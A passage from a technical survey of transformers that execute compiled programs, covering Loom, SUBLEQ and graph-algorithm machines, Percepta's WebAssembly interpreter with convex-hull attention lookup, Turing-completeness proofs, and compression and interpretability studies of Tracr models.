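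On an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card, one pass takes about 10 milliseconds. Snake needs about 84 passes for each move, or 0.8 seconds at that speed. A shooting game in the style of Wolfenstein needs about 500 passes, or five seconds, per update. For interactive use, Turkcan's software can skip the transformer and run the instructions in the interpreter. The project page includes a playable level of Doom, but the compiled code for its enemies runs in the interpreter rather than the transformer.

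Turkcan also put the model on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired for a particular task. Instead of using softmax, this version finds the best-matching position, or the best two if their scores are close, and copies from there. It doesn't store a score for every pair of positions, so it needs 4 MB of memory instead of more than 16 MB. A pass takes about 0.3 seconds, 30 times as long as on the graphics card, because the chip processes the positions one after another. At 300 MHz, that is about 90 million clock cycles for one instruction. The only test reported on the chip itself adds 1 to 5.

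One objection to such machines is that a real computer has to run the transformer. Papailiopoulos accepts this but points out that a pass consists only of matrix multiplications and a few simple functions. An FPGA could hold the weights and feed its output back into its input, without an ordinary processor. Turkcan's chip comes close to this design. It answers the objection in principle, but it takes 90 million cycles per instruction, so it doesn't justify building computers this way.

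### What C programs can and cannot do

The compiler accepts integers, comparisons, `if`, `while` and `for`, fixed-size arrays, and functions that it can inline. That list does not include floating-point numbers, structs or recursion. This subset is enough for fairly complex programs, such as the Sudoku solver and the games, but most existing C code would have to be rewritten.

Numbers are the tightest restriction. In the default model they have eight bits and run from −128 to 127. The default memory has only 64 cells, while the largest model described has 224 cells and 1,792 instruction positions. More cells would soon require longer numbers, because programs store pointers in ordinary memory cells and eight bits can't distinguish more than 256 addresses. Longer numbers and more positions both widen the residual stream. Moving to a larger model also requires recompiling the C program, because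 the compiled instructions contain absolute positions.

Some instructions give undefined results when a program misuses them. LOAD and STORE expect a pointer to an existing memory cell, and any other pointer makes the attention head attend to an unintended position. FIND searches the memory for a value and returns the index of the cell that contains it. If cells 1 and 2 both contain the value, attention averages their indices, 00000001 and 00000010, bit by bit. Bits are encoded as −1 and +1, so the two lowest bits average to 0 and the result is not a valid index. If no cell contains the value, the head returns the closest bit pattern or a mixture of several. The compiler assumes that the values are unique but doesn't check.

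### SUBLEQ without attention

*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* uses 23 layers: two for reading the instruction, two for reading the data, seven for the subtraction, two for writing, six for adding 1 to the program counter and four for the jump. The layers handle one bit at a time, so longer integers need repeated passes.

The paper argues that this network needs less computation than a looped transformer, $O(n \log n)$ per pass instead of $O(n^2)$, where $n$ measures the size of the memory. But the $O(n^2)$ figure is for full attention. If only the scratchpad attends to the whole sequence, as Giannou and colleagues suggested, the computation for attention falls to a similar level and most of the advantage disappears.

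The count of 23 is also doubtful. In the printed proofs, the network multiplies the outputs of different layers, which a plain stack of ReLU layers can't do. For bits stored as 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ equals the product $xy$, so the mistake can be fixed, but the fix may take more layers. Separately, the proof makes the jump depend on a single bit of the difference and treats a difference of zero as "do not jump". SUBLEQ should jump at zero, and the instruction that ends the program relies on that jump.

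The collection *threshold-computers* contains working machines built without attention, from threshold neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a limit and 0 otherwise. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Apart from its 256 bytes of memory, the SUBLEQ machine has 194 neurons and 548 parameters. Its arithmetic and its jump decision are correct for all 65,536 pairs of operands. A larger machine implements RISC-V, a standard instruction set for real processors, so it can run C programs from an ordinary compiler. It has 64 KB of memory and about 8.6 million parameters. These machines are logic circuits in the form of a neural network, and they show that a computer made of neurons doesn't need attention. However, they need separate neurons for each memory cell, whereas Loom's attention looks up every cell's address with the same few weights.

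### A second memory for graphs

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, extended SUBLEQ to work on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. A graph with $n$ nodes has an adjacency matrix of $n^2$ numbers, one for each pair of nodes. Storing this matrix in the residual stream would make the transformer wider for every larger graph. They keep the matrix $\tilde{A}$ outside and give the transformer a new type of attention head that multiplies by it:

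$$\tilde{A}\;\mathrm{softmax}\left(x\,W_{QK}\,x^\top\right)x\,W_{OV}.$$

When the attention part selects node $i$, the multiplication by $\tilde{A}$ gives every other node the weight of its edge to node $i$.

Their machine therefore has two memories, an ordinary one and a read-only one for the graph. In each instruction, the first address becomes a pair of addresses with a flag. If the flag is set, the machine reads the matrix entry for that pair of nodes; otherwise, it reads an ordinary cell. Everything else works as in SUBLEQ. The machine has 11 layers and three heads, and its width is the same for every graph.

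Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also set the weights for particular algorithms directly, without an instruction set. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes from one node to all the others, takes 17 layers, and depth-first search takes 15. A combined 19-layer model can run Dijkstra's algorithm, depth-first search or breadth-first search, and it was correct in every test.

Keeping the width constant requires high numerical precision. Each node's address is a point on a circle, given by a sine and a cosine, so it takes only two dimensions. With 1,024 points spread evenly around the circle, a neighbouring address scores only 0.00002 below the correct one, whereas with binary addresses the gap is always at least 2. To separate neighbours as sharply as Loom does, softmax would need a $\lambda$ of about one million. The proofs avoid this by assuming an attention head that always picks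 the highest score exactly. The tests used softmax with additional layers for rounding. If a graph is too large for the available precision, the model can give wrong answers or never halt.

### Newer machines

A wider residual stream can reduce the number of layers further. Papailiopoulos asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent, for a SUBLEQ transformer. After some correction, the agent set the weights of a four-layer model. The model's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, one for each integer it can represent, so longer integers would quickly make it impractical.

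*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) again puts the program in the weights. It compiles the description of a Turing machine into a transformer or a recurrent network.

All these machines are separate networks that only run programs. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, contrasts them with circuits compiled into a general language model. Sah's circuits add, subtract and multiply inside such models, but they have a fixed depth and can't run a loop of unlimited length. Qwenputer, also from 2026, puts a complete 32-bit RISC-V processor into extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5-4B, and its extension QwenPU can run a second, very small language model as a C program. The processor advances only when the large model produces a token, and Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, give a figure of about 25,000 tokens for every character that the small model writes.

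## Running a program as a growing sequence of tokens

The SUBLEQ machines and Loom overwrite a fixed set of positions on every pass. A language model normally can only add tokens, not change earlier ones. It can still run a program by writing down the result of every step and using attention to look up the earlier results that the next step needs.

The main example comes from the AI company Percepta. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that reads a WebAssembly program as input tokens and executes it. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction set, and existing compilers can translate C and C++ into it.

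The network has seven layers and a width of 36, with 18 attention heads of two dimensions each in every layer. Each MLP has 36 hidden units, and each unit multiplies the ReLU of one weighted sum by another weighted sum. Going by the printed code, the network has about 63,500 weights, not counting those that read and write tokens. Like the networks that Tracr and ALTA compile, it has no layer normalisation.

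### Adding 3 and 5

WebAssembly keeps its working values on a stack. To add 3 and 5, a program puts both numbers on the stack and then calls an instruction that replaces them with their sum:

| Instruction | Values it needs | Value written to the trace | Change in stack depth | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 3` | none | 3, for slot 1 | +1 | 3 |
| `i32.const 5` | none | 5, for slot 2 | +1 | 3, 5 |
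| `i32.add` | slots 1 and 2 | 8, for slot 1 | −1 | 8 |

A fourth instruction reads slot 1 and outputs 8. Each value in the trace takes four tokens, one per byte, and a fifth token records the change in stack depth. No instruction needs more than five tokens.

The transformer has no place to store the current depth of the stack, so it computes the depth by adding up all the changes so far. If every token has the same key, an attention head weights them equally and returns the average of their values. The three changes above add up to 1 and all the other tokens contribute 0, so after $n$ tokens the average is $1/n$, and multiplying by $n$ gives the depth, 1. The transformer computes the program counter the same way, with a jump adding more or less than the usual step.

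### An address in two dimensions

To read a stack slot or a memory cell, a head has to find the token that wrote to that address. Loom's binary addresses take ten dimensions for 1,024 positions, but Percepta's heads have only two. A value stored at address $j$ therefore gets the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a head that wants address $q$ uses the query $(q, 1)$. Their dot product is

$$2jq - j^2 = q^2 - (q - j)^2.$$

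The first term is the same for every key. The second is zero if $j = q$ and otherwise reduces the score, so the right address always wins. For $q = 3$ the scores are:

| Address $j$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (4, −4) | (6, −9) | (8, −16) | (10, −25) | (12, −36) |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

(A copy of the post prints the second number as $j^2$, without the minus sign. The score would then grow with $j$, and the head would always return the highest address.)

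On Percepta's curve, the nearest wrong address scores exactly 1 less than the right one, however many addresses there are. The addresses stay apart as their number grows, unlike those on Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's circle, but the numbers get larger, so precision is still a limit. At $q = 5{,}000$, the right address scores 25,000,000 and its neighbours score 24,999,999, and single precision can't represent the second number exactly. Double precision raises the limit to addresses of about 95 million.

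### Finding the latest write

In the addition example, the program writes to slot 1 twice, first 3 and then 8. Both values have the key $(2, -1)$, so they get the same score. Percepta's heads average over ties, so the output would be 5.5.

Tzamos requires each lookup to return the most recent value, but a key that depends only on the address can't achieve this. One solution is to add a small bonus $\epsilon t$ to the second number of the key, where $t$ is the step at which the value was written. The score becomes

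$$q^2 - (q - j)^2 + \epsilon t.$$

As long as the bonus stays below 1, it can break ties between writes to the same address but can't give a wrong address the highest score. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, looking up slot 1 gives the 3 from step 1 a score of 1.01, the 5 in slot 2 a score of 0.02, and the 8 from step 3 a score of 1.03, so the head returns 8.

This also requires high numerical precision. For a run of a million steps, $\epsilon$ must be below one millionth. At address 10 the score is about 100, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are almost eight millionths apart, so rounding would often erase the latest step's bonus. A program could avoid this by having the software that stores the keys discard the older of two entries for the same address.

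### Searching the hull

A transformer generating tokens normally compares each new query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so the work per token grows with the length of the trace, and the total work grows with its square. This becomes impractical for programs that run for millions of steps.

A two-dimensional key is a point in a plane, and a query is a direction. The point farthest in that direction has the highest score, and it always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Along the upper edge of the hull, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall. A search can therefore compare two neighbouring points to find which side the peak is on, then discard the other side.

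Suppose there are eight addresses, from 0 to 7, and the head is looking up address 3. Address 3 scores 9 and address 4 scores 8, so the peak is at 3 or below. Address 1 scores 5 and address 2 scores 8, so the peak is at 2 or above. Comparing 2 and 3 then shows that the peak is at 3. Each comparison halves the number of candidates, so a million points take about 20 comparisons. Percepta's software updates the hull whenever the model writes a token.

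Taking the hull does not shorten the list of addresses, because every point $(2j, -j^2)$ lies on a curve that bends downwards and is therefore a corner of the hull. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, an account on austegard.com of an independent rebuild, attributes the speed-up to the single peak rather than the size of the hull. The rebuild measured a 35-fold gain over an ordinary scan at 50,000 entries. The number of comparisons alone would suggest a gain of about 3,000-fold, but the measured gain was smaller because processors scan lists very quickly.

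The hull does help with overwritten values, because the recency bonus places an old value directly below the new one at the same address. The old value is then inside the hull, where no later lookup can select it.

The method requires hard-max attention, in which each head selects only the key with the highest score. The printed model code uses ordinary softmax, which gives every key some weight and so has to process all of them. Tzamos proposes an approximation that finds the $k$ highest scores and applies softmax only to those, which would take on the order of $k + \log n$ operations for $n$ keys. Three-dimensional keys would also work, but he expects the advantage to shrink quickly in higher dimensions.

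### Speed and Sudoku

Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU. With at most five tokens per instruction, that is at least 6,000 instructions per second, compared with about 100 for Loom on a graphics card. The aggregator daily.dev lists a demonstration of the Hungarian algorithm running at the same speed. The algorithm pairs up two groups so that the values assigned to the chosen pairs have the lowest total.

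For Sudoku, Percepta compiled an ordinary solver and had the transformer execute it. Tzamos reports 100% accuracy and says that a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala took less than three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, a three-minute run would produce 5.4 million tokens. Over such a run, each head would compute about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ scores without the hull, while a hull search needs about $1.2 \times 10^8$ comparisons.

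Tzamos compares these results with those of trained networks, which do well on easy Sudokus and fail on hard ones. But the transformer was given the solver as part of its input, so it did not work out how to solve the puzzles itself. The results are better evidence of exact execution than of an ability to solve Sudokus, since a single wrong token early in the trace could have ruined everything after it.

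### Were the weights compiled or trained?

Secondary accounts disagree about how the weights were produced. Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use*, for example, describes the interpreter as a transformer that Percepta trained. Tzamos does write that the model "learns an interpreter", which suggests training, but in the next sentence he mentions the "compilation machinery" that his team built to generate the weights.

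Percepta's code supports the second description. On GitHub, Percepta summarises its transformer-vm repository as "Compile programs directly into transformer weights." An outside developer's port, *mlx-transformer-vm*, lists the original's parts, which include a graph of operations, a scheduler and a module that constructs the weights analytically. These are much the same stages as in Tracr. Judging by its file name, the scheduler uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best assignment under constraints. Percepta therefore compiled the interpreter. Tzamos's remarks about training concern future language models with two-dimensional heads.

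The company also published a follow-up post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*. According to a short machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, the post is about converting traditional programs into weights. In the first post, Tzamos had already suggested putting a particular program into the weights so that the model doesn't have to receive it as tokens. The original code seems to support this, since the port's list includes a "specialize" command, and "specialize" is the usual term for fixing an interpreter's program in advance.

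### Why not call an ordinary interpreter?

Readers on Hacker News raised most of the objections within days, in the thread *Executing programs inside transformers with exponentially faster inference* (u1hcw9nx, 2026). Many complained that the post, which came without code or weights, lacked essential details. Several could not tell whether the Sudoku solver had been learned from examples. The later release of transformer-vm addresses much of this complaint. Percepta's repository listing shows an update on 25 March 2026, two weeks after the post.

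A more lasting objection is that language models can already write a program and have an ordinary interpreter run it. The commenter mike_hearn argued that this approach should have been the benchmark, and that a real processor will always run instructions faster than a neural network can. Percepta's machine executes thousands of instructions per second, while an ordinary processor executes billions. Another reader suggested that if starting an external program takes too long, developers could build a WebAssembly interpreter into the software that runs the model.

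Tzamos argues for internal execution because every intermediate step appears in the trace, whereas an external tool returns only a result. Some readers added that a model could notice a mistake halfway through and change course. But the commenter krackers pointed out that a program can also print its intermediate values. In a reply, hedgehog gave the more practical reason that frequent calls to outside tools interrupt batching, in which a server processes requests from many users together. This interruption could matter for short calculations, but Percepta published no measurements of it.

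Readers also disputed Percepta's claim in the post that the execution is differentiable, which would allow a larger model to learn through it. Yorwba replied in u1hcw9nx's thread that hard-max attention is not differentiable with respect to keys and queries. If a query changes slightly, the head usually still selects the same token, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. Training could adjust the values that a head copies but would get no signal about which address to read. Training with softmax would restore the gradient but lose the fast search.

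### Independent versions

The rebuild on austegard.com began before its makers had access to Percepta's code. Oskar Austegard, a software architect without a background in machine learning, gave Percepta's post to an AI agent and asked it to test the claims. In a day and a half, the agent wrote about 6,000 lines of Python and built a transformer with the same width and head size as Percepta's. The transformer supported 12 instructions and had five active heads and 964 compiled parameters. Its trace matched an ordinary interpreter's token for token on every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition.

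To track the stack depth, the agent made each step read the previous total and add its own change, which proved simpler than Percepta's method of averaging over the whole trace and multiplying by its length. The agent also tried to train a transformer for the same task. The trained model learned to fetch the right numbers from the stack but had trouble adding them, and even after a staged curriculum it got only 39 of 50 traces completely right.

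According to the later documentation of oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, the machine has since grown to 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly and has its own way to compile C programs. The reported speeds are 2.1 to 3.1 million steps per second in Python and 67 to 126 million in Mojo, a faster language. The Mojo figures are hard to accept as the speed of a transformer, because at that rate a processor core has only a few dozen clock cycles per step, too few to multiply a vector by all the matrices of a seven-layer network of width 36. The Mojo version probably skips most of the transformer's arithmetic.

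Another project, *llm provable computer*, compiles a small assembly language into a similar runtime, written in Rust. It adds a cryptographic proof to each trace so that others can check the result without trusting whoever ran the program.

### Fixed memory and growing traces

Loom and Percepta's interpreter use memory and time differently:

| | Turkcan's Loom, default model | Tzamos's interpreter |
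|---|---|---|
| Location of the program | instruction positions | input tokens |
| Changing a value | overwrites the memory cell | adds a newer entry to the trace |
| Size of the stored state | constant | grows with execution time |
| Layers | 8 | 7 |
| Work per instruction | one pass over all 1,024 positions | up to 5 new tokens, with lookups that take logarithmic time |
| Size of integers | 8 bits | 32 bits |
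| Main limit | number of memory cells | length of the trace and numerical precision |

Counting every layer, Loom updates 8,192 vectors for each instruction and Percepta's interpreter at most 35. This explains much of its advantage in speed.

Loom, however, needs less memory for long runs. Its whole state takes about 0.6 MB in single precision. Percepta's transformer produces a two-dimensional key and a two-dimensional value in each of its 126 heads for every token, which takes about 2 kB per token. If the software keeps them all, a trace of a million tokens takes 2 GB, even if the program only changes a single variable repeatedly.

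The software could delete entries that newer ones have replaced, since no lookup will select them again. As in an ordinary computer, the stored state would then grow with the number of addresses in use instead of the running time. Another way to avoid growth with running time is to use a pretrained model with a recurrent state of fixed size. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) uses such a state as the memory of a compiled processor.

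### What the universality proofs assume

A machine is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, which requires memory without a fixed limit. Loom's memory is fixed, so it isn't Turing complete.

A growing trace removes this obstacle, and Tzamos states that two-dimensional heads are enough for Turing completeness. This claim is about the architecture rather than his interpreter. WebAssembly programs with 32-bit addresses can reach at most 4 GB of memory, however long the trace becomes. The key $(2j, -j^2)$ has a similar limit, because fixed-precision numbers can distinguish only finitely many addresses. A proof that relied on such keys would need precision that grows with the computation.

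The Poggio Lab at MIT states the general result in a common form, that attention-based models can solve any problem a standard computer can, given enough time and memory. The meaning of "memory" differs between theorems. Some proofs let the numerical precision or the number of parameters grow with the input, so a longer input may need a different model.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep both constant and let only the context window grow. Their transformer imitates a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue, reading symbols from the front and adding new ones at the back. A transformer with a limited window works similarly, losing its oldest token whenever it writes another. Li and Wang prove that a window of $s$ tokens provides the same power, up to constant factors, as a Turing machine with $s$ memory cells. But the machine can read only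 the front of the queue, so to reach another symbol it has to copy everything ahead of that symbol to the back. One step of the Turing machine can therefore take about $s$ tokens, compared with at most five for an instruction in Percepta's machine.

Most earlier proofs also assumed hard attention, as Percepta's fast search does. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) proves Turing-completeness for transformers that use softmax and write intermediate tokens. The proof builds on C-RASP, a relative of RASP that works by counting. With only causal masking, which stops each token from attending to later ones, the proof covers inputs made of a single repeated symbol and some other restricted forms. For arbitrary inputs, the proof also requires position encodings that depend on the distance between tokens.

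## Packing a compiled program into fewer dimensions

Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every variable, so its models are wider than their programs need. Trained networks can instead store a variable along any direction of the residual stream, even one that overlaps with the directions of other variables. Lindner and colleagues therefore used training to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions. They wanted to make the models more realistic and to study how a network packs variables when researchers already know what those variables are.

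### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is anything a network keeps track of, such as whether the current token is "x". In many networks each feature has its own direction in the space of stored vectors. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small trained networks can store more than $d$ features by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition.

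Suppose three equally important features have to share two dimensions. The best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The network stores the sum of the directions of all active features. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then applies a ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two. The −1/2 is interference, a false signal that one feature causes in the reading of another.

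| Active features | Stored vector | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the result is exact. With two, both come out at half their value, and with three, the directions cancel and all three come out at zero. The arrangement therefore needs sparse features, which are inactive most of the time. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

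Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension a feature occupies by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. Each feature in the triangle occupies $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$ of a dimension, so the three together fill the two dimensions available.

The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Without it, the readings of −0.5 would count as errors. A linear network never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps the most important ones and drops the rest, much like principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which data vary most. Elhage and colleagues gave a network with a ReLU five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored only two, at right angles, as a linear network would. It stored more as the features became sparser.

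One-hot encodings suit superposition because exactly one value is active at a time. A variable with three values fits into two dimensions without loss, and $K$ values fit into $K-1$ dimensions if all their directions are equally far apart.

### One matrix for the whole residual stream

Let the compiled model have $D$ dimensions and the compressed one $d$. Lindner and colleagues train a single matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, in which each row is the new direction for one compiled dimension. When a layer writes a vector $v$, the model multiplies it by $W$ and adds the resulting $d$ numbers to the residual stream. When a layer reads, the model multiplies the residual stream by $W^\top$ to get back to $D$ dimensions. What one layer writes as $v$ thus reaches a later layer as

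$$v\,W\,W^\top.$$

The matrix $WW^\top$ has a row and a column for every compiled dimension. Its diagonal entries show how much of each feature survives, and the other entries show the interference between features, like the 1 and the −1/2 in the triangle. (The paper prints $W^\top W$, which would be correct in the notation of Elhage and colleagues, where $W$ has the opposite shape. Here $W$ is $D \times d$, so that product is only $d \times d$ and does not compare features.) If $WW^\top$ were the identity matrix, the compressed model would behave exactly like the compiled one. $WW^\top$ cannot be the identity when $d$ is smaller than $D$, so training must determine which entries matter.

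All the other weights stay frozen. Training adjusts $W$ to minimise the average over inputs $x$ of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \sum_{\text{layers } i} \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2.$$

The first term measures the error in the final output, using cross-entropy for categories and squared error for numbers. The second compares the output $h_i$ of each compiled layer with the output $\hat h_{W,i}$ of the same layer in the compressed model, to discourage solutions that produce the right answer through a different computation. For `frac_prevs` in six dimensions, $W$ has only 84 entries. Each run still takes 300,000 training steps, which take one to four hours on two processor cores, depending on the model.

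Lindner and colleagues considered using a different matrix for each layer or training the other weights as well. Either change would probably make the models more realistic but also freer to depart from the program.

The method shrinks only the residual stream, while the MLPs keep all their hidden units. A network computes in superposition, rather than only storing features that way, if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has hidden units. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that a small network learns to do this when training penalises the fourth power of each error. An earlier version of the experiment used squared errors, and other researchers found that it had not produced computation in superposition. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 when errors are squared, and as much as 10,000 of them when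 errors are raised to the fourth power. The fourth-power loss is therefore much lower for small errors on every function than for complete failure on a few.

### From 14 dimensions to six

The running-fraction program `frac_prevs` compiles to 14 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues reduced these to about six without hurting performance, but error began to rise below six.

For a version compressed to eight dimensions, $WW^\top$ shows that the features essential to the calculation mostly got dimensions of their own. These features are the input dimension for the token "x", the variable `is_x` and the output `frac_prevs`. The compressed model dropped the unused tokens "a", "b" and "c". It kept the one-hot position features, but they overlapped with one another, as one would expect of features that are never active together.

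The dimension for `is_x` also overlapped somewhat with the input dimension for "x". The first MLP computes `is_x` from that input, so the two carry almost the same information. Programs contain many such pairs because each variable depends on earlier ones.

PCA with eight components did not separate useful from useless features in this way. It depends only on how much the stored vectors vary, and a useless feature can vary more than a useful one. For example, if the four letters are equally common, the dimension for "a" has about twice the variance of `frac_prevs` on inputs of four tokens, because a running average varies less than a single token does. The compression loss, by contrast, depends on what the later layers do with each feature.

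### A different code for positions

The second case study was `sort_unique`, Tracr's program for sorting lists without duplicates. It stores each token's position in the sorted order in a variable called `target_pos`. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

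Lindner and colleagues traced most of the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, but the compressed model appears to use a single dimension whose value encodes the position. Training changed the encoding even though the loss explicitly penalised any departure from the compiled layers. Other weightings of the two loss terms gave similar results.

Lindner and colleagues note that the compiler's labels no longer describe the compressed model exactly, so the model cannot serve as a perfect ground truth for testing interpretability tools. But they suggest that researchers could learn how networks tend to represent information by studying where the labels fail, without having to reverse-engineer a whole model.

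### How far do algorithms compress?

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed Tracr programs for reversing and sorting a sequence. They added a ReLU to the compression so that small interference could cancel, as it does in the triangle. They also trained transformers of the same shape from scratch.

To estimate how many features a model used, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each stored vector from a few directions in a long list. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total activity, the number of effective features is

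$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Ten directions with equal shares give $F = 10$. If one direction accounts for nearly all the activity, $F$ is close to 1.

The reversal program compiles to 45 dimensions, but both the compiled and the trained models settled at about 12 effective features. The sorting models settled at about 10. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the width below these numbers, the models lost features and then stopped working. No model stored more effective features than it had dimensions.

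The likely reason is that these programs lack sparse features. In a language model, a feature for a particular person can be inactive in nearly every text. In a sorting program, every position has a token, an index and a target place, so several features are active at once and interfere with each other on every input.

This result is hard to compare directly with the overlapping positions in `frac_prevs`, because Lindner and colleagues looked at overlap between known features, whereas Bereska and colleagues estimated a total that depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues also call their finding preliminary. In both experiments, though, much of the saving came from dimensions the program never needed.

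### Is it still the same program?

The weakest requirement is that the compressed model gives the same outputs as the original, and many different programs can meet it. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) examined 10,000 of the random RASP programs they generated. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% had an exact copy in the set.

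Sun and Toneva (2026) did something similar on purpose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two count. From each program they trained 100 transformers that had to keep its algorithm. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so you can tell almost nothing from accuracy about which algorithm a given transformer uses. Comparing the transformers' internal vectors did separate the algorithms. On a scale where 1 means the comparison cannot tell two groups of models apart, the different sorting programs scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting programs.

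A stricter requirement is that the model computes the same intermediate variables. Cosine similarity is a poor test of this because it compares encodings. The compressed `sort_unique` still seems to represent the target place, with the same meaning and use, so the algorithm may be unchanged at the level of the RASP program. Sun and Toneva's more tolerant measure, which allows for any linear transformation between two sets of vectors in both directions, could also miss this. A linear map can turn a one-hot vector into a number, but it can't turn the number back into a one-hot vector with three or more values.

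The strictest requirement is that the later layers use the variable in the way the program does. An interchange intervention tests this by running a model on one input while replacing one of its internal values with the value from another input. For example, when `frac_prevs` runs on "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the program returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Replacing `is_x` with its values for "cxxa", which are 0, 1, 1, 0, changes the output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. A network that contained `is_x` but calculated the fraction straight from the tokens would still return 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, so it would fail this test even though it was right on every ordinary input.

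Compression makes such a shortcut possible. The directions for `is_x` and the token "x" overlap, so the attention head that should average `is_x` also picks up part of the token itself. Some of the answer may therefore bypass the MLP through a connection that the program doesn't contain. Lindner and colleagues compared layer outputs but did not intervene on them, so their experiments don't show how much the compressed model relies on this connection. The same problem is more serious in larger networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference in the weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, not just its behaviour on one example.

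The evidence suggests that both compressed programs produce the same outputs as their uncompressed versions, and that `sort_unique` probably also keeps the same variable in a new encoding. It does not establish that either program keeps the same causal structure.

### Training a network to keep a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) discarded the compiled weights instead of compressing them, and trained new transformers whose causal structure had to match the compiled model's. They objected to testing interpretability tools on compressed Tracr models because compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, and because any component that was entirely zero before compression stays zero.

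Their method starts from interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues developed. The researchers decide in advance which head or MLP of the new transformer should correspond to each head or MLP of the compiled one. During training they make the same interchange in both models and penalise any difference between the outputs. The chosen components form the circuit, the part of the network that should carry out the compiled program's computation.

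This leaves the components outside the circuit uncontrolled. Gupta and colleagues describe a three-node network that should compute $3x + 2$, with only one node in the circuit. Suppose that node computes $3x + 2$, the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. At $x = 1$ it correctly returns 5. If the circuit's node is instead given its value for $x = 4$, the network correctly returns 14. But if only the node that computes $x$ is given its value for $x = 4$, the network returns 8 instead of 5, even though that node should not affect the output.

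With the original method, components outside the circuit still influenced the output. The strict version prevents this by also making interchanges outside the circuit and penalising any change in the correct output. A third penalty applies to errors the model makes without interventions. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed every interchange test on the validation data, both inside and outside the circuit.

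The collection has 86 models, of which 85 come from Tracr programs. The other performs indirect object identification. For example, if a text mentions Anna and Tom and then has Tom hand over a drink, the model must name Anna as the person who receives it. Most models took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card. Larger or more demanding versions can take much longer. *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, has its own model for indirect object identification, with six layers and a width of 64, which took 70 hours to train on an H100.

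These semi-synthetic models resemble normally trained transformers more closely than Tracr's models do. In a model for `frac_prevs`, the weights of the first MLP have nearly the same distribution as in a normally trained transformer, while most of Tracr's weights are zero. Searching for circuits also gives results closer to those for normal models. However, Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were unusually small, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfection, which may disadvantage gradient-based methods.

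The known circuit shows which head or MLP computes a variable, but not the direction or code in which the component stores it. Components outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output, because an interchange can't detect a value that is the same for all inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set such components to zero instead, the output changed. Each model also performs only one small task, so it has too few features to show much superposition.

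### Checking explanations against the answer key

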